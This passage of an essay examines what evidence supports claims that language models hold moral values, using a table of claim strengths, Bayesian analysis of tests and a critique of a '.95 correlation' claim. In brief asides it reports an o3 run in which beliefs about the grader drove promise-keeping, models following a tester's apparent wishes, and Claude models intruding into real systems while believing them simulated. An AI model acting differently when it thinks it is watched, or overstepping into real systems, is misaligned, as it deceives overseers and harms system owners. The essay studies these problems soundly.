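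An alignment claim does not require competence in this strong sense. A hospital could accept a model that reliably treats patients fairly without understanding fairness. But the model's reasons still matter in practice. If it treats patients fairly only because of how the hospital's forms are laid out, it may stop when the forms change. Haas and colleagues similarly argue that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale.

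Researchers also disagree about whether human judgements should be the standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values a model should have. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, question the focus on matching human verdicts. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) examines whether a model's reasoning withstands scrutiny. This is difficult because, as the paper notes, good moral reasoning can be hard to tell from persuasive rhetoric.

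### Five strengths of claim

The following ordering combines these proposals with the evidence on wording, contamination, cues and behaviour. It is new and not a published standard. The statements in the last column come from a hypothetical study of cheating.

| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would defeat it | What researchers may say publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model gives this answer to this prompt | Repeated runs of the exact prompt, with the version, settings, date and raw replies | The answer is rare when repeated, or a program misread it | "This version called the act wrong in 96 of 100 runs." |
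| 2. The answer is stable across equivalent prompts | Wordings, labels and orders chosen in advance, with every result reported | The answer reverses when the labels or order change | "It called the act wrong in all 20 formats we tried." |
| 3. The pattern holds on new content and when cues about the test vary | Unpublished vignettes, edits that should and should not matter, and prompts with and without signs of a test | The pattern disappears on new content, ignores a change of meaning or follows the tester's apparent wishes | "It tends to condemn cheating in written scenarios." |
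| 4. The answers predict behaviour in realistic tasks | Predictions made in advance about what the model will advise or do | The scores are unrelated to conduct | "Models with higher scores cheated less in these tasks." |
| 5. The value persists under pressure and further training | Long tasks in which acting on the value has a cost, repeated after each update | The conduct changes with the incentive, the length of the task or the training | "The tendency survived these pressures and these updates." |

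Public statements often go beyond the evidence. According to Scientific American, Dillion and colleagues had 900 people evaluate advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The evaluators rated GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The researchers wrote that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The ratings support a claim about how people judged a particular set of answers. To support a claim about expertise, the researchers would also need evidence that the advice stays good on problems that are unfamiliar or whose important details are hard to spot. Joshua May, a co-author of the roadmap, objects that the term "moral expertise" assumes a capacity that researchers have no tests for.

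Stability comes before prediction in the table because a test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. Lin explains that a test with a reliability of .40 can't correlate above about .63, even with a perfectly measured outcome. If small changes of wording scatter a model's fairness ratings, those ratings will predict its treatment of patients poorly, even if it has a firm disposition to be fair. But a reliable test can still be invalid. For example, a clinical thermometer placed in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time, and that reading is well below the water's temperature.

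In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test models on new content without human ratings of their answers. They had language models generate 1,000 vignettes and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added irrelevant material, such as an emotional story, extra details or an unrelated chat history. The models often listed a different number of features, but the similarity in meaning between the lists stayed above a threshold set in advance.

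This result is more encouraging than that of the 2025 experiment by Kilov and colleagues, in which models lost their advantage over people on unfamiliar, less clearly signposted scenarios. But the two experiments measured different things. This one measured stability, and a model that overlooked the same important feature with and without the noise would look stable. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues rely on earlier studies to argue that models do well on the clean versions. They add that stability is informative only if the added material could plausibly have changed the answers, so they used two kinds of distraction taken from earlier experiments.

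Another advantage of avoiding a human standard is that it doesn't rely on online survey data, which are becoming less trustworthy. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on recruitment platforms may be compromised, and evidence that contamination of 3% to 7% can distort a result. If participants use chatbots to answer a survey, a model's answers may closely match theirs partly because language models wrote both.

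Some measures designed for models predict what the models write. Lin describes a test by Ma and colleagues that measured how positively or negatively models responded to 5,000 neutral words. Its scores correlated at more than .85 with the sentiment of text the models later generated. But word associations are much closer to the tone of a text than moral ratings are to actions. Human trait names can also lead to wrong predictions. In simulations of Milgram's obedience experiment, models told to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no assigned personality.

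Claims that a model's values persist should be limited in time. The workflow paper cites a study that found substantial changes in GPT-4's performance between its March and June 2023 versions, and warns that validation of one version may not hold for the next. Training can also change what drives a model's behaviour, as it did in the o3 run where beliefs about the grader came to have much more influence on whether the model kept its promises. To claim that a value survives training, a developer has to repeat the behavioural tests afterwards, because the old vignette scores may no longer predict the same conduct.

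### Tests that could count against a value

Sühr and his co-authors borrow a principle from Paul Meehl, who argued that a good theory should face "grave danger" from its tests. A test meets this standard if a false theory would probably fail it. Many comparisons between models and people do not. On a five-point personality scale, for instance, human averages in one large sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Because some items are reverse-scored, a model that always chose the same option could also score near the middle and look human.

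Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change a researcher's confidence. Let V mean that the model has the value in question:

P(V | pass) = P(pass | V) × P(V) / [P(pass | V) × P(V) + P(pass | not V) × P(not V)]

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a researcher initially gives V a probability of .5. A familiar set of vignettes is easy to pass, so a model with the value would pass with probability .95 and a model without it with probability .85. After a pass, the probability of V is:

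(.95 × .5) / (.95 × .5 + .85 × .5) = .475 / .900 ≈ .53

Now suppose the researcher designs a harder test that a model with the value would pass with probability .90 and a model without it with probability .30. After a pass, the probability is:

(.90 × .5) / (.90 × .5 + .30 × .5) = .450 / .600 = .75

The harder test is more informative, even though a model with the value is slightly less likely to pass it, because the ratio between the two pass rates is 3 for the harder test and about 1.12 for the easy one. About ten passes on easy tests would raise the probability to .75, but only if the tests were independent. Ten sets of vignettes with the same format and the same obvious wrongdoing are not independent, because a model that can pass one without the value can probably pass them all.

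Failing the easy test would be more informative than passing it. The probability of V would fall from .5 to .25, since a model without the value is three times as likely to fail (.15 compared with .05). Familiar vignettes can therefore help identify bad models even when a pass provides almost no evidence that a model is good.

Researchers designing a discriminating test have to ask what else could produce a pass, then include cases where that alternative would fail. Lin gives an example from research on theory of mind. Llama 2 70B outscored both people and GPT-4 on a test of recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. The model did well because it attributed ignorance to the speaker whatever the story said, and it kept doing so when researchers added stories implying that the speaker did know. A moral test could similarly include cases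 in which an act that looks wrong is justified, so that a model can't pass by condemning everything.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the model predicts what people would approve of and writes that. Vignettes with obvious answers can't distinguish this from having the value. A task is more likely to distinguish them if the model has to find the morally relevant fact and then act on it even though doing so hinders its assigned goal. Even then, researchers have to judge how often a model with the value would pass and how often a model without it would. They can estimate these rates by testing models deliberately trained to have or lack a particular disposition, but those models may differ from ones that acquired it in ordinary training.

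### One harmful response and many good ones

One harmful response shows that a model can behave harmfully under the test conditions, but even many acceptable responses can't show that it never will. If a model gives 500 responses and none are harmful, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful responses is about 3/500, or 0.6%, which would allow up to about 6,000 harmful responses in a million similar conversations. This limit applies only if users' prompts resemble the tested ones, which nobody can guarantee when users can write anything.

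The asymmetry applies to claims about what can happen. One bad answer doesn't reveal the model's true values any more than one good answer does. A model with a strong tendency to behave well can still, on rare occasions, give a harmful response in an unusual situation. The developer may still need to fix this, depending on how much damage the response could do and how often the situation will arise.

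Sometimes even the harmful response is an artefact. The clearest case is a scoring error, where a program records a harmful choice that the model did not make. A test may also leave the model no acceptable option, or count caution as failure. Lin describes an example of each, from research on reasoning and theory of mind. Critics of one set of puzzles found that some had no solution, so any answer counted as wrong. In the faux pas test, GPT-4 would not commit to an answer when asked whether a character knew something, but answered correctly when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or did not know.

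Sometimes a model chooses the harmful option for a reason unrelated to the harm. It may favour whichever option comes last, misunderstand the story or follow an instruction to play a villain. Researchers can check for this by reading the raw reply, reversing the order of the options, asking the model what happened in the story and removing the villain role. If the model then stops choosing the harmful option, its original choice is poor evidence of a harmful value.

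An artefact of the experiment may still be a real hazard. A model that always picks the last option would deny treatment to the wrong patient whenever the hospital's software listed the options in the wrong order. A model that mistakenly believes a situation is simulated can also do harm, as the intrusions by Claude models into real systems showed. Whether a response is an artefact therefore depends on the claim. The same response can be useless as evidence about what a model values and still be good evidence that the model is unsafe for a particular job.

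### Testing the claim based on .95

A company could announce that GPT-3.5 "shares human moral values because its ratings correlate .95 with people's". The obvious basis would be the 2023 article by Dillion and colleagues, which reports the correlation but does not make this claim.

The evidence supports the claim that, on the original test, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated closely with average human ratings when the prompt included four worked examples. The company could publish that claim as it stands.

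The correlation would probably hold under equivalent prompts, because changing the labels is unlikely to make GPT-3.5 rate cruelty above rescue. Its answers to more contested questions are much less stable. In Park and colleagues' study, reversing the order of the options reversed its stated politics. Oh and Demberg found that many of its preferences in self-driving-car dilemmas also changed when they revised the experiment. The company could claim that the model ranks clear cases consistently, but not that it has stable moral positions.

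GPT-3.5's ratings still correlated highly with people's on coherent new versions of moral scenarios, but much less on rewordings that people often found confusing. The October 2026 version of the rewording study, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, emphasises that the loss of similarity to people's ratings varies between models and advises researchers to check it for each experiment. The high correlations also do not show how GPT-3.5's ratings would change if the prompt gave different cues about what the tester wanted.

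Dilemmas provide stronger evidence against the company's broad claim. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the summary of a study by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, who gave models the trolley problem and similar cases to test whether they could assist with legal decisions. The study found that GPT's decisions differed markedly from people's. GPT-3.5 often refused to decide, while GPT-4 favoured the greatest overall benefit and largely ignored an instruction to decide based on duties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people. A model can therefore agree with people about theft and rescue but differ from them when moral considerations conflict.

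The correlation contains no information about behaviour. To support that part of the claim, the company would have to use GPT-3.5's ratings to predict how the model would behave in realistic tasks, then observe whether it does. Jung and colleagues found that questionnaire scores did not usefully predict models' behaviour, so there is little reason to assume that these predictions would succeed.

Nie and colleagues found that the version of GPT-3.5 trained with human feedback agreed less with people on moral stories. Their set of stories was small, but the company has no basis for saying that further training leaves the model's moral judgements unchanged.

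Saying that a model "shares" a value with people to the same degree requires measurement invariance, and according to the workflow paper, comparing average scores requires a strong form of it. The word "human" is a separate problem, since the average rating of one group of participants isn't a set of values common to all people. Haas and colleagues raise this as the problem of pluralism. The correlation of .95 also gives little support for the word "because". A model that only predicted human ratings could reach the same correlation, so it barely changes the probability that the tested model holds the values behind those ratings.

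### Whether the criteria are too strict

Psychologists could object that few human tests would pass these criteria. Answers to hypothetical trolley dilemmas predict people's real choices modestly at best, and many human scales lack measurement invariance across countries. Hospitals hire nurses without proof that their values will hold under every pressure, so it may seem unfair to demand such proof of a model.

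The criteria apply to claims, so a modest claim needs only modest evidence. A researcher who only reports how a model rated 20 vignettes doesn't have to observe its behaviour for a year. The same limits apply to tests of humans. A few trolley dilemmas would not give a psychologist enough evidence to certify that a particular nurse would treat patients fairly.

Employers also know much more about people before any test begins. A nurse has a work history, references and a licence, and decades of research on other people help to interpret her answers. On one widely used personality questionnaire, people's scores correlate at .76 to .84 with their scores eight weeks later. Researchers can't assume they have the same background for a model released last month. A nurse's unnoticed prejudice affects the patients she sees, while copies of one model could repeat the same error in thousands of hospitals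 on the same day.

The objection is right that no finite set of tests can prove that a value will persist under every pressure, but no model or person could meet a standard that required such proof. The strongest public statement in the table therefore covers only the pressures and updates that researchers have tried. How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. A company can accept weaker evidence for a writing assistant that it can withdraw in an hour than for a system that allocates organs.

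Tests whose scores have no clear psychological meaning may still be useful. Sühr and his co-authors discuss Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have driven progress because they rank models reliably, even when the scores change from one test set to another. They accept this but point out that the rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data. A developer could therefore use vignettes to compare candidate versions from one training run, provided the versions rank the same way on behaviour. The argument gives much less support to a public league table of models from different companies.

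A hospital could use vignettes in the same limited way, to reject models that fail on obvious cases of unfairness. It could then give the remaining models old waiting lists, vary the patient details that should and should not matter, and compare the resulting rankings before any model affects a real patient.
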